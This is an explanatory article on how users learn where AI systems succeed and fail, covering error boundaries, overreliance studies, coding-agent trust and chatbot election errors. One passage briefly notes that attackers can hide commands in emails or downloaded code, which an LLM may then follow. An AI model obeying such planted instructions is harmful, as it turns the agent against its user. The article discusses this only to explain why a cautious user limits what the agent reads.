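# How users learn when an AI system works and when it fails, and how they share what they find

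## Knowing when to rely on an AI system

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system form rules of thumb about which tasks it does well and which it gets wrong. They use these rules to decide which answers to accept, check or discard. Such rules are useful with any imperfect machine, but they have become more important with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a spam filter, which does one job, an LLM translates, writes code and summarises meetings, and it does some tasks much better than others. Its fabricated answers are also often as fluent as its correct ones.

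Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created the web framework Django, has documented in unusual detail how he arrived at such rules. He writes much of his software with coding agents, which are programs that use an LLM to write, run and correct code with little supervision. In October 2025, Willison (2025) began to suspect that a key skill in working with them was sensing when he didn't need to review every line closely, a thought he found deeply uncomfortable. By the next spring, he could describe more specifically when he trusted them. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), Willison named Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, as the first model he trusted, but only for "classes of problems that I've seen it tackle before". His standard example is a JSON API endpoint, a web address that returns records from a database in a standard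 format. Two months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even in software that other people depend on.

Willison (2026) treats security repairs differently. In September 2026 he and a colleague, Alex Garcia, audited his database tool Datasette with the help of three AI models, then spent almost a week on the fixes. For most of the flaws, one person produced an automated test that exposed the problem and the other produced the repair, so that two people looked at each flaw.

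Deciding whether to rely on an agent involves judging how likely it is to make a mistake and how serious that mistake would be. Willison is relaxed about a small personal tool whose bugs would hurt only its owner. Osmani (2026), an engineer who helps build a coding tool, similarly asks in *The Code Nobody Reads* whether each change touches a part of the system sensitive enough to deserve extra scrutiny. A competent user can usually estimate the harm from the situation without knowing much about AI, but the likelihood of a mistake depends on the system and has to be learned.

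### Mental models, overreliance and underreliance

Willison's beliefs about where his agents succeed and fail are part of his mental model of them. A mental model is a user's internal picture of how a system behaves, including when it is likely to be right. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) write in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that people use this model to decide whether to accept or override an output. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) express the part about reliability as a formula, m: x → {T, F}. For each input x, the mental model m gives T if the user trusts the system to handle that input correctly and F if not. A perfect m would match the system's error boundary, the division between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Real mental models are imperfect because users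 see a limited number of cases and have limited memory and attention.

Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts, with 95% accuracy, whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. The doctor uses the predictions to choose patients for a costly support programme, and after a year concludes that the system is trustworthy for elderly patients. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 patients are elderly and that all five wrong predictions are about the other 40. A doctor who accepts every prediction makes five mistakes. Overruling the system on every younger patient would avoid those five but add 35 new ones, because the system was right about the other 35. The belief helps only if the doctor uses it to decide which predictions to question, accepting the 60 for elderly patients and thinking hard about the remaining 40, of which one in eight is wrong.

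Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines both terms this way. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the definitions to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. It also widens overreliance to include giving a system a decision that it should not make at all.

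Reliance refers to what a person does. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a programmer overrelies by accepting generated code that contains a security hole, and may do so despite having the expertise to act differently. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match what a person does. Someone short of time, for example, may accept an answer they half doubt. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the kind of case at hand.

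Overreliance gets most of the attention because its results can be dramatic, as when lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had invented. Underreliance is harder to notice, because a user who ignores good advice, whether after seeing the system fail or from overrating their own ability, never finds out how it would have helped. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially just as harmful.

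A person who rejects every output will catch every error, so a count of errors caught cannot by itself show good judgement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, therefore calls for measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A user who accepts everything will also score well if the system is very accurate, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* does not count this as appropriate reliance, because such a user is merely complying.

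### Failure heuristics and trust cues

Two different kinds of heuristic, or rule of thumb, help users make these decisions. One is the failure heuristic, a rule about which kinds of input or task a system tends to fail on. Professional translators have many of these. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 translators, conducted in January and February 2026. One rated LLM translation into Standard French as fair and into Quebecois or colloquial French as inadequate. Another found translation from Arabic into English adequate and from English into Arabic subpar. A translator who needed the meaning of something trending on TikTok preferred a Google search to ChatGPT, while a specialist in Sanskrit and other older Indian languages thought LLMs better than dictionaries for accurate definitions. Translators can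 apply these rules before seeing any output, because each rule is about a kind of task.

A trust cue is a surface feature, such as fluent wording or a known brand, from which people infer reliability. According to *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022), people make this inference through "trust heuristics", which are mental shortcuts from a feature to a judgement. A regulator's certificate, for example, can trigger the authority heuristic, by which people follow an expert body. Some users have a machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more reliable than humans, and others take the ability to explain an answer as a sign of competence, whatever the explanation contains. Liao and Sundar's own term, "trustworthiness cue", is broader than "trust cue" because it also covers such things as measured accuracy. LLMs have many such surface features. Ibrahim and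 colleagues list citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing, all of which resemble how an expert communicates, and warn that users may confuse stylistic polish with reliability.

Cues and rules can lead a user to opposite judgements of the same text. Suppose that the Arabic translator asks a well-known chatbot to translate an English leaflet into Arabic. The draft's fluency, tidy layout and brand are all reasons to accept it, but under the translator's rule about working into Arabic, it should be checked line by line. If the same chatbot translates an Arabic letter into rather stiff English, the stiffness is a reason to doubt the draft, but under the rule it is more likely to be good than the leaflet. The brand doesn't help the translator decide which draft to trust more, because it is the same for both. A client who reads no Arabic and has never compared the two directions would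 have only the cues to judge by.

Trust cues can be useful. Liao and Sundar distinguish founded from unfounded heuristics, and the same heuristic may be either, depending on who uses it. For example, people tend to think better of an AI system when it agrees with them. Agreement is some evidence that the system is right if the user is an expert in the task, but very little if the user is a novice. Liao and Sundar also argue that designers should favour cues that take a lot of effort or resources to produce, since the maker of a poor product will find them harder to fake.

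Willison's experience shows that such a cue becomes less reliable when it takes little effort to produce. A software repository with a hundred recorded changes, a good introductory page and automated tests used to be a fairly sure sign that somebody had taken care over it. With a coding agent, he can produce such a repository in half an hour, and from the outside he cannot tell it from one made with care, even among his own projects. He now asks instead whether anyone has used the software for a couple of weeks, which is evidence about how it performs. Osmani guesses that code that fails in live use often looks fine to a reviewer. If he is right, reading the code more closely would not fully solve the problem.

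### Explanations and descriptions of behaviour

Cabrera and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that developers can give users to help them judge an AI system. An explanation gives the reason for a particular output, as when an email program highlights the words that led it to mark a message as spam. A behaviour description covers what the system tends to get right and wrong across a group of cases. One of their sample descriptions is that a filter incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. Another is that an image-captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing, which also helps users work out what the right caption probably is.

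The difference matters when users decide whether to rely on the filter. Users who see the highlighted words still have to judge, for each message, whether those words were good grounds for the decision. Knowing about the marketing emails can help them by showing them which part of the spam folder to search, even if they have no idea how the filter works.

Willison compares coding agents to another team in a large company that provides a service for resizing images. He would read the team's documentation, resize some images, and look at the code only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to lose. But the agent does have a record of getting straightforward things right.

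Knowing when to rely on a system mainly requires knowing how it behaves, though knowing how it works can help. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish functional mental models, which represent how a person could use a system, from structural ones, which describe how it works. Knowing how a system works sometimes leads directly to a rule of thumb about when it will fail. Willison points out that developers have no reliable way to separate the text an LLM should process from the instructions it should follow, so an attacker can hide commands in an email or downloaded code. When his agent is running without restrictions, he therefore tries not to give it instructions from repositories he distrusts. An explanation can also be less helpful, if users take its mere presence as a sign of competence and trust the system because of it.

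### Where the rules come from

A user can learn a failure heuristic from someone else or discover it on their own. It usually comes from developers, who test a system, notice that it does badly on some group of cases and tell users, perhaps in a note beside the output or in a training stage before first use. Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers cannot always simply repair a failure they know about, because fixing one problem in a model that has learned from data can cause failures elsewhere, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to obtain. A warning is useful in the meantime, though it can cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

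Users may need only regular use and feedback to find a rule for themselves. In the situation that Bansal and colleagues study, a person receives a case and the system's recommendation, decides whether to follow it, and learns how the decision turned out. Over many cases, the person forms a picture of the system's competence. Users can also look for the system's limits deliberately. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), Willison says the only way to find them is to keep pushing until the technology stops working. He advises people to set aside any task that a model fails and try it again in six months.

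Learning from use can lead people to trust a system too much. Willison has noticed that each time an agent writes correct code without his close monitoring, he becomes more willing to trust the next piece, and he fears that he will one day do so "at the wrong moment". He calls this a case of the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see a risky short cut as ordinary because nothing has gone wrong yet. A user who stops checking a class of work also stops collecting good evidence about it, since some errors can be found only by checking.

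These ways of learning exist for a single person and for a community.

| | One person | A community |
|---|---|---|
| Told | Reads a developer's warning or goes through training before use | Members pass on rules in forums, blogs and meetings |
| Found | Notices patterns in daily use, or tests the system on purpose | Many users test a system and combine their reports |

Pooling connects the rows of the table because users can tell others the rules they find. In October 2026, Willison was due to co-host an evening in San Francisco where people building things with coding agents would compare notes on what they were trying and what they had not yet figured out. He also uses his blog to share such notes with a larger audience.

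Sharing findings saves new users from repeating others' mistakes, but people can end up applying a rule well beyond what was tested. In August 2026 Willison had two models build video games and found them dull. At a conference on 25 September he reassured the audience that designing a fun game was still something only people could do. Willison recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that soon afterwards he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games a lot more fun, and it did. Anthropic had released that model three days before the talk.

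## What makes a system's failures easy or hard to learn

Users can form a good rule of thumb for when a system fails only if its errors follow a pattern they can notice and remember. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether there is such a pattern. Of two equally accurate translation programs, one might fail on every legal document and on nothing else, while the other fails on one sentence in twenty for no reason its users can see.

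### The error boundary as a function

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function, f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, which is T if the system's output h(x) for input x is correct and F if it is wrong. A user's mental model m is perfect if m(x) = f(x, h(x)) for every x. Overreliance occurs where m is T and f is F, and underreliance where m is F and f is T.

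A spam filter's error boundary separates the messages it sorts correctly from those it sorts wrongly. This differs from its decision boundary, a more common term in machine learning, which separates the messages it marks as spam from those it lets through. There may be wrongly sorted messages in both the spam folder and the inbox.

A person and a system often have different information about the same case. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take prescribed medicines, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the system may have test results the doctor hasn't seen. If the system's errors depend on information the user doesn't have, even a very attentive user can't predict all of them.

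### Parsimony and stochasticity

An error boundary is parsimonious if a short description is enough to pick out the errors. Bansal and colleagues measure the length by writing the description as a logical formula. Suppose that a system for predicting hospital readmissions errs in these cases:

(age = old AND blood pressure = high) OR (age = young AND blood pressure = low)

A literal pairs a feature with a value, such as "age = old", and each bracketed group of literals is a conjunction. This formula has two conjunctions of two literals each. A system that erred only for older patients with high blood pressure would need only one conjunction, so its boundary would be more parsimonious.

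Stochasticity is the extent to which errors and correct outputs remain mixed after cases are sorted by the best description of when the system fails. If a system always errs for young patients with low blood pressure and never for anyone else, its error boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets one in ten of those patients right, the boundary is slightly stochastic, and a doctor who overrules it on all of them will sometimes discard a correct prediction.

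Errors can look random to users for several reasons. A model may have learned a simple pattern that is wrong for some borderline cases. It may use information that the user lacks, so two patients who look identical to the doctor get different predictions. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable from any data the hospital has.

### The assembly-line experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of these properties with a game set on an assembly line. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each object on the line, an AI system called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". The player could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Players could see features such as the object's colour, shape and size, but the researchers had generated the correct labels at random.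 Players therefore could not learn to label the objects themselves, and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Each condition had 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not really trying. This may also have removed players who tried but never found the rule, in which case the results overstate how well people learn.

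On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. The paper describes one player whose Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overruling Marvin on small red circles, and was surprised when it failed on small blue ones. She learned to overrule those too, made one more mistake on a red one, and only then concluded that colour didn't matter. Her early rule was over-fitted, meaning it missed some of the cases where Marvin failed. A player who distrusted Marvin on all small objects would have made the opposite mistake and over-generalised.

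Players scored higher when a single conjunction, such as "red and square", described the errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, since there were more possible rules to consider. But when the number of features stayed the same, scores rose as the researchers added conditions to a single conjunction. In a companion paper, Bansal and colleagues report that boundaries with fewer conditions are easier to learn. Both results can hold because each extra condition also narrows the group of objects on which Marvin fails. A player who hasn't found the rule has fewer chances to lose money if Marvin fails only on small blue circles than if it fails on every circle.

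The researchers then made the errors less regular by changing how often Marvin failed on objects that fitted the formula and on objects that didn't. The expected gains in this table are derived from the payoffs.

| Error rate on objects outside the formula | Error rate on objects fitting the formula | Expected gain from accepting, outside / fitting | Share of players choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
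| 0% | 100% | +4 / −16 cents | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 0% | 85% | +4 / −13 cents | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 0% | 70% | +4 / −10 cents | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 15% | 85% | +1 / −13 cents | Stayed close to 50% |

Players could cope with a formula that sometimes gave a false alarm, although more noise made it harder for them to trust Marvin and learn the rule. They hardly improved when errors also occurred outside the formula. This may be partly because even a player who knew the formula could expect to gain only 1 cent from each object worth accepting. Still, the result suggests that users may struggle to learn when real systems fail, since those systems seldom confine their errors to one group of cases. Seven years after *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) reported this result, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

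### Two systems with the same accuracy

The game's payoffs can show how much a learnable pattern is worth. Suppose 20 of 100 objects are blue squares. System A is wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. System B is also wrong about 20 objects, but its errors are scattered among all colours and shapes.

Both systems are 80% accurate, but only A helps the player earn money. A player who knows A's rule accepts 80 labels at 4 cents each and computes the 20 blue squares, earning $3.20. With B, the player can't tell which labels are more likely to be wrong, so each one has an 80% chance of being correct. Accepting all 100 earns $3.20 on the 80 correct labels and loses $3.20 on the 20 wrong ones, which leaves the player with nothing, the same as computing every object.

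At these payoffs, B, whose errors are scattered, would have to be 96% accurate to match A, whose errors are predictable and which is 80% accurate. If B is right with probability s, accepting everything earns an average of 4s − 16(1 − s) cents per object, which equals A's 3.2 cents when s is 0.96. Mistakes made while learning the rule reduce A's advantage, because each blue square the player wrongly accepts costs as much as four correct acceptances earn. Five such mistakes would bring A's total down to $2.40.

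### Planted failures in a StarCraft game

Even a short, perfectly reliable rule can be very hard to find. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Players with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies. They could control both groups themselves or hand one to an AI agent.

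The researchers planted failures in the agents that made them perform badly in about a third of the waves. An agent stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Each player did the task alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after working through explanations of its behaviour.

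The players' mental models and scores improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Players who understood the planted failure chose better when to use the agent. Many also used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the failure never occurred. Unlike players of the assembly-line game, they could use a good failure heuristic to change which cases the agent faced.

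The condition about the odd number of marines contains only two literals, the same number as "small and circle". It was hard to find, probably because few people would think of checking whether the number of marines was odd. Experienced players also had expectations from commercial games, whose AI opponents rarely fail so badly. Some decided that the agent was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others explained its behaviour in human terms, for example by saying it was "scared of the big enemies". Some even rejected a correct explanation that they had understood, reasoning that no person would fail that way.

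The same project had earlier produced an agent whose failures could not be summed up in any useful rule. It played Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies, and seemed to play cleverly. But its score fell sharply when the researchers removed enemies, which should have made the game easier. Druce and colleagues concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning anything general about the game.

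### The jagged frontier

A system's error boundary is called a jagged frontier when the system fails on some tasks that people find easy and succeeds on some that they find hard. Users of such a system can't rely on the rule of trusting it with easy tasks and checking the hard ones, although people often expect a machine to fail at the same tasks they find difficult.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularized the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did better work on a range of realistic tasks. The researchers also chose a task that was beyond the model's abilities but not obviously harder. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Although the finding is now dated as a guide to what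 models can do, the consultants' difficulty in telling which tasks GPT-4 could handle is a more general problem.

A jagged frontier can be easy to learn. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which doesn't confuse people even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing with language. The paper proposes that two things affect how people respond to a frontier: alignment, which is how well the frontier fits the user's prior expectations, and clarity, which is how certain the user is about what the system can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs fewer examples. But a user can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the failures are very noticeable.

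Anthis and colleagues proposed these factors to explain the unexpected finding that errors on easy tasks did not reduce people's use of a tool significantly more than errors on hard tasks. They have not yet tested the factors by varying how learnable the errors are. The distinction is still useful because it separates how strange a system's failures are from how predictable they are. The planted failures in StarCraft were strange but perfectly predictable once a player knew the rule.

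A chatbot's failures are harder to learn than a calculator's, partly because chatbots converse like people. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that users apply mental models from deterministic machines and from human teamwork, and that neither describes generative AI accurately.

### Uneven abilities in 2026

AI systems have advanced greatly since 2023, but their abilities are still uneven. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

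A month earlier, Claude had done badly on questions that a careful person could answer from an official website. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude made errors on one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

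NPR reported the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), along with Anthropic's reply. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the product ordinary people use. The nonprofit responded that it had gotten similar results on the web interface. If the nonprofit is right, the choice of interface doesn't explain the error rate.

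An expert guided the work on the proof, and a computer could reject any faulty step, whereas the chatbots answered voters' questions with no such check, so the two results don't compare one system under equal conditions. Still, a voter who hears about the proof might reasonably expect the same company's chatbot to know a registration deadline, and in October the proof would have been a poor guide to whether it did.

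Other tests have had similar results. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT also listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

Some of these failures follow patterns that a user could learn. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable. But where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. This pattern is simple, and a user could easily remember to check anything that varies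 by nation. American election rules vary even more, since deadlines and procedures may depend on the state, county or precinct, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out.

Other failures are more like Marvin's stochastic errors. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who gets a right answer once can't be sure of getting it again. Many of the errors in the Post's test came from websites with false information, some of which seemed to be partly AI-generated. These errors have a definite cause, but they will look random to a voter who doesn't open the cited pages. Gardner found that the choice of platform mattered more than the choice of question, so a voter's best rule may be about which chatbot to ask. That rule is simple, but someone who uses only one chatbot can't discover it.

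### When a weaker system is the better partner

Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI system may make a better partner than a more capable but complicated one. This is a conjecture, since their study did not compare two such systems. The example of A and B shows that it can be true in principle, because A would still beat a 95% accurate system whose errors were scattered.

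Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, looked for the effect in computer simulations. Their simulated user sees the system's confidence, p, and either accepts its answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving a case takes effort worth λ, and the user then gets it right with probability a. Accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The user should therefore accept when

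p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

In the main simulations, the user was always right (a = 1), the penalty for effort was 0.5 and the penalty for a mistake was 1, which gives a threshold of 0.75. Below it, the system's accuracy makes no difference because users solve those cases themselves. A developer could therefore accept lower accuracy below the threshold if this put more correct answers above it.

This worked on a dataset the researchers had designed to illustrate the idea. Training a simple model for the team's expected payoff lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654 per case. The same approach did not work on four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected payoff, which rewards the model's confidence in the right answer, mostly rose on these datasets, but the actual payoff, which depends only on whether the final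 decisions are right, fell on all four.

On two of the datasets, retraining apparently failed because it produced a model whose advice was never worth taking. On one of the credit datasets, it reduced the simple model's accuracy from 73% to 48% and the actual payoff from 0.575 to 0.5, which is exactly what the simulated user earns by solving every case alone. The payoff on the reoffending dataset was also 0.5.

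The researchers also searched exhaustively for better models on simplified versions of the data with only two features. On two of the real datasets, the gain was less than 0.01 per case. On the other two there was a loss, which they attribute to overfitting. The simulations involved no people and did not test whether a simpler error pattern is easier to remember, so they do not settle the matter. They do show that making a model less accurate does not guarantee a better team, even when the model is trained to improve the team's performance.

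The advantage of a predictable system also depends on what the user can do when it fails. In the game, the compute button was always right. Suppose instead that players had to judge A's blue squares themselves and were right 60% of the time. They would then lose an average of 4 cents on each of those objects, and their total would fall from $3.20 to $2.40. If they accepted everything from a system with scattered errors and 93% accuracy, they would earn $2.60, so the more accurate but less predictable system would now be the better choice. A weak system may also lead its users into bad decisions. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to such decisions. The study's researchers want evaluators to examine how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

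Predictability matters less when users can easily check a system's output. Alpöge did not need to know in advance which steps of a proof Claude would get wrong, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Similarly, a voter can check the deadline on the official election website in a minute or two.

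## How people generalise from the successes and failures they see

A user who has seen a chatbot answer ten questions still has to guess how well it will answer the eleventh. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that what users gain from an AI system depends partly on whether they can find out where it is reliable. Several experiments have examined how people predict a system's performance from the answers they have seen, and where those predictions go wrong.

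### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do elementary maths, but no more or less confident that it can answer questions about Japanese literature.

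To measure the function, they ran a survey on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of LLMs, covering logic puzzles and subjects such as law and chemistry. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

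For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimate, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The dataset therefore contains more revisions than random pairs would have produced.

People's revisions were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT would correctly identify the pair that did about 81% of the time. A simple model using only whether the LLM's first answer was correct would do so 60% of the time, and GPT-4, shown ten examples, 64%. BERT's predictions also suggest that failures affect people's estimates more than successes do. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46%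 after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Explaining their reasons, one participant wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question," and another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know."

### When a more capable model does worse

A more capable model can perform worse in use if people draw the wrong conclusions from its successes. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user may correctly use the first model only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do any maths.

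Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The first model gets 100 right and none wrong, because the user gives it only the arithmetic. The second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If each right answer adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts c, the first model is worth 100 to the user and the second is worth 200 − 100c. When a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good (c > 1), the second model is the worse choice for this user, even though it can answer everything the first can and more.

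Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real LLMs, using BERT to estimate how likely people would think each LLM was to answer a question correctly. If that belief was b, the LLM scored b for a right answer and α(1 − b) for a wrong one, and the researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. A high α represents a user for whom mistakes are serious, and who gives the LLM a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α). When this threshold was 50%, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). At 99%, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379).

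This reversal is small, and GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and for both models they would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The models differ by about one percentage point, an estimate based on 500 pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its mistakes easier to foresee. All eight models are now old, and the researchers expected the function to change as people learned more about LLMs.

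In a smaller test, participants judged answers without knowing which came from people and which from LLMs. Their confidence predicted the people's performance better than it predicted the LLMs', perhaps because they were judging both by what they knew about people.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume an able person does better than a less able one on every task, and that everyone does worse on harder tasks. Under these assumptions, failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones reveal the most about ability. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. A teacher who starts out thinking a student is equally likely to be strong or weak should raise the probability that the student is strong to 75% after a right answer to a hard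 question, but only to 55% after a right answer to an easy one. A wrong answer should lower that probability from 50% to about 9% if the question was easy, and to about 33% if it was hard.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Right answer to a hard question | 75% |
| Right answer to an easy question | 55% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 33% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 9% |

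This reasoning is sound for students but can mislead people about an AI system, because they also have to judge which tasks are hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux model perceived difficulty as λ times the difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times the true difficulty for the AI. The higher λ is, the more people project human difficulty onto the system.

They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test, measuring difficulty by the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly and failed about one in five at every level of difficulty. But participants gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest. They expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT about half as much as it would affect another person. They also gained more confidence after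 a success on a hard question and lost more after a failure on an easy one, though the effect was smaller for failures.

Experience corrected this only partly. In another experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours.

| | Blue (easy for people) | Green (hard for people) |
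|---|---|---|
| Person's success rate | 78% | 23% |
| AI's success rate | 66% | 66% |

The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. At the end, 55% of them chose the best policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. The other half saw the same AI presented as an anonymous black box, and 73% of them chose the best policy while 15% gave everything to the AI. The human-like presentation apparently encouraged people to expect the AI's abilities to follow a human pattern.

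The payoffs may also have made the mistake hard to notice. Over ten problems of each colour, the best policy would average 14.4 right answers, while giving every problem to the AI would average 13.2. Participants saw results only for the option they picked, so those who stopped giving blue problems to people could no longer see how well people did on them.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to mistakes that no sensible person would make. They showed about 900 current and expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the failures as equally useless but not equally reasonable. In the researchers' hypothetical example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable mistake, and advice on brands of baby food an unreasonable one. Unreasonable failures reduced trust 75% more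 than reasonable ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly 6 and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the unreasonable failures discouraged people from using a good tool.

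People also project their own preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked participants to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in problems about risk, waiting for money and sharing it. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, and those with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. Using a theoretical model, He and colleagues show that bringing an AI's choices closer to people's can leave such users worse off, because these users already underestimate how far its choices differ from people's and may respond by delegating decisions they would do better to make themselves.

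### One ability or several

A user who thinks of an AI system as either clever or stupid will expect it to be about equally good at everything. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested how far people think this way. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose LLMs that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each set.

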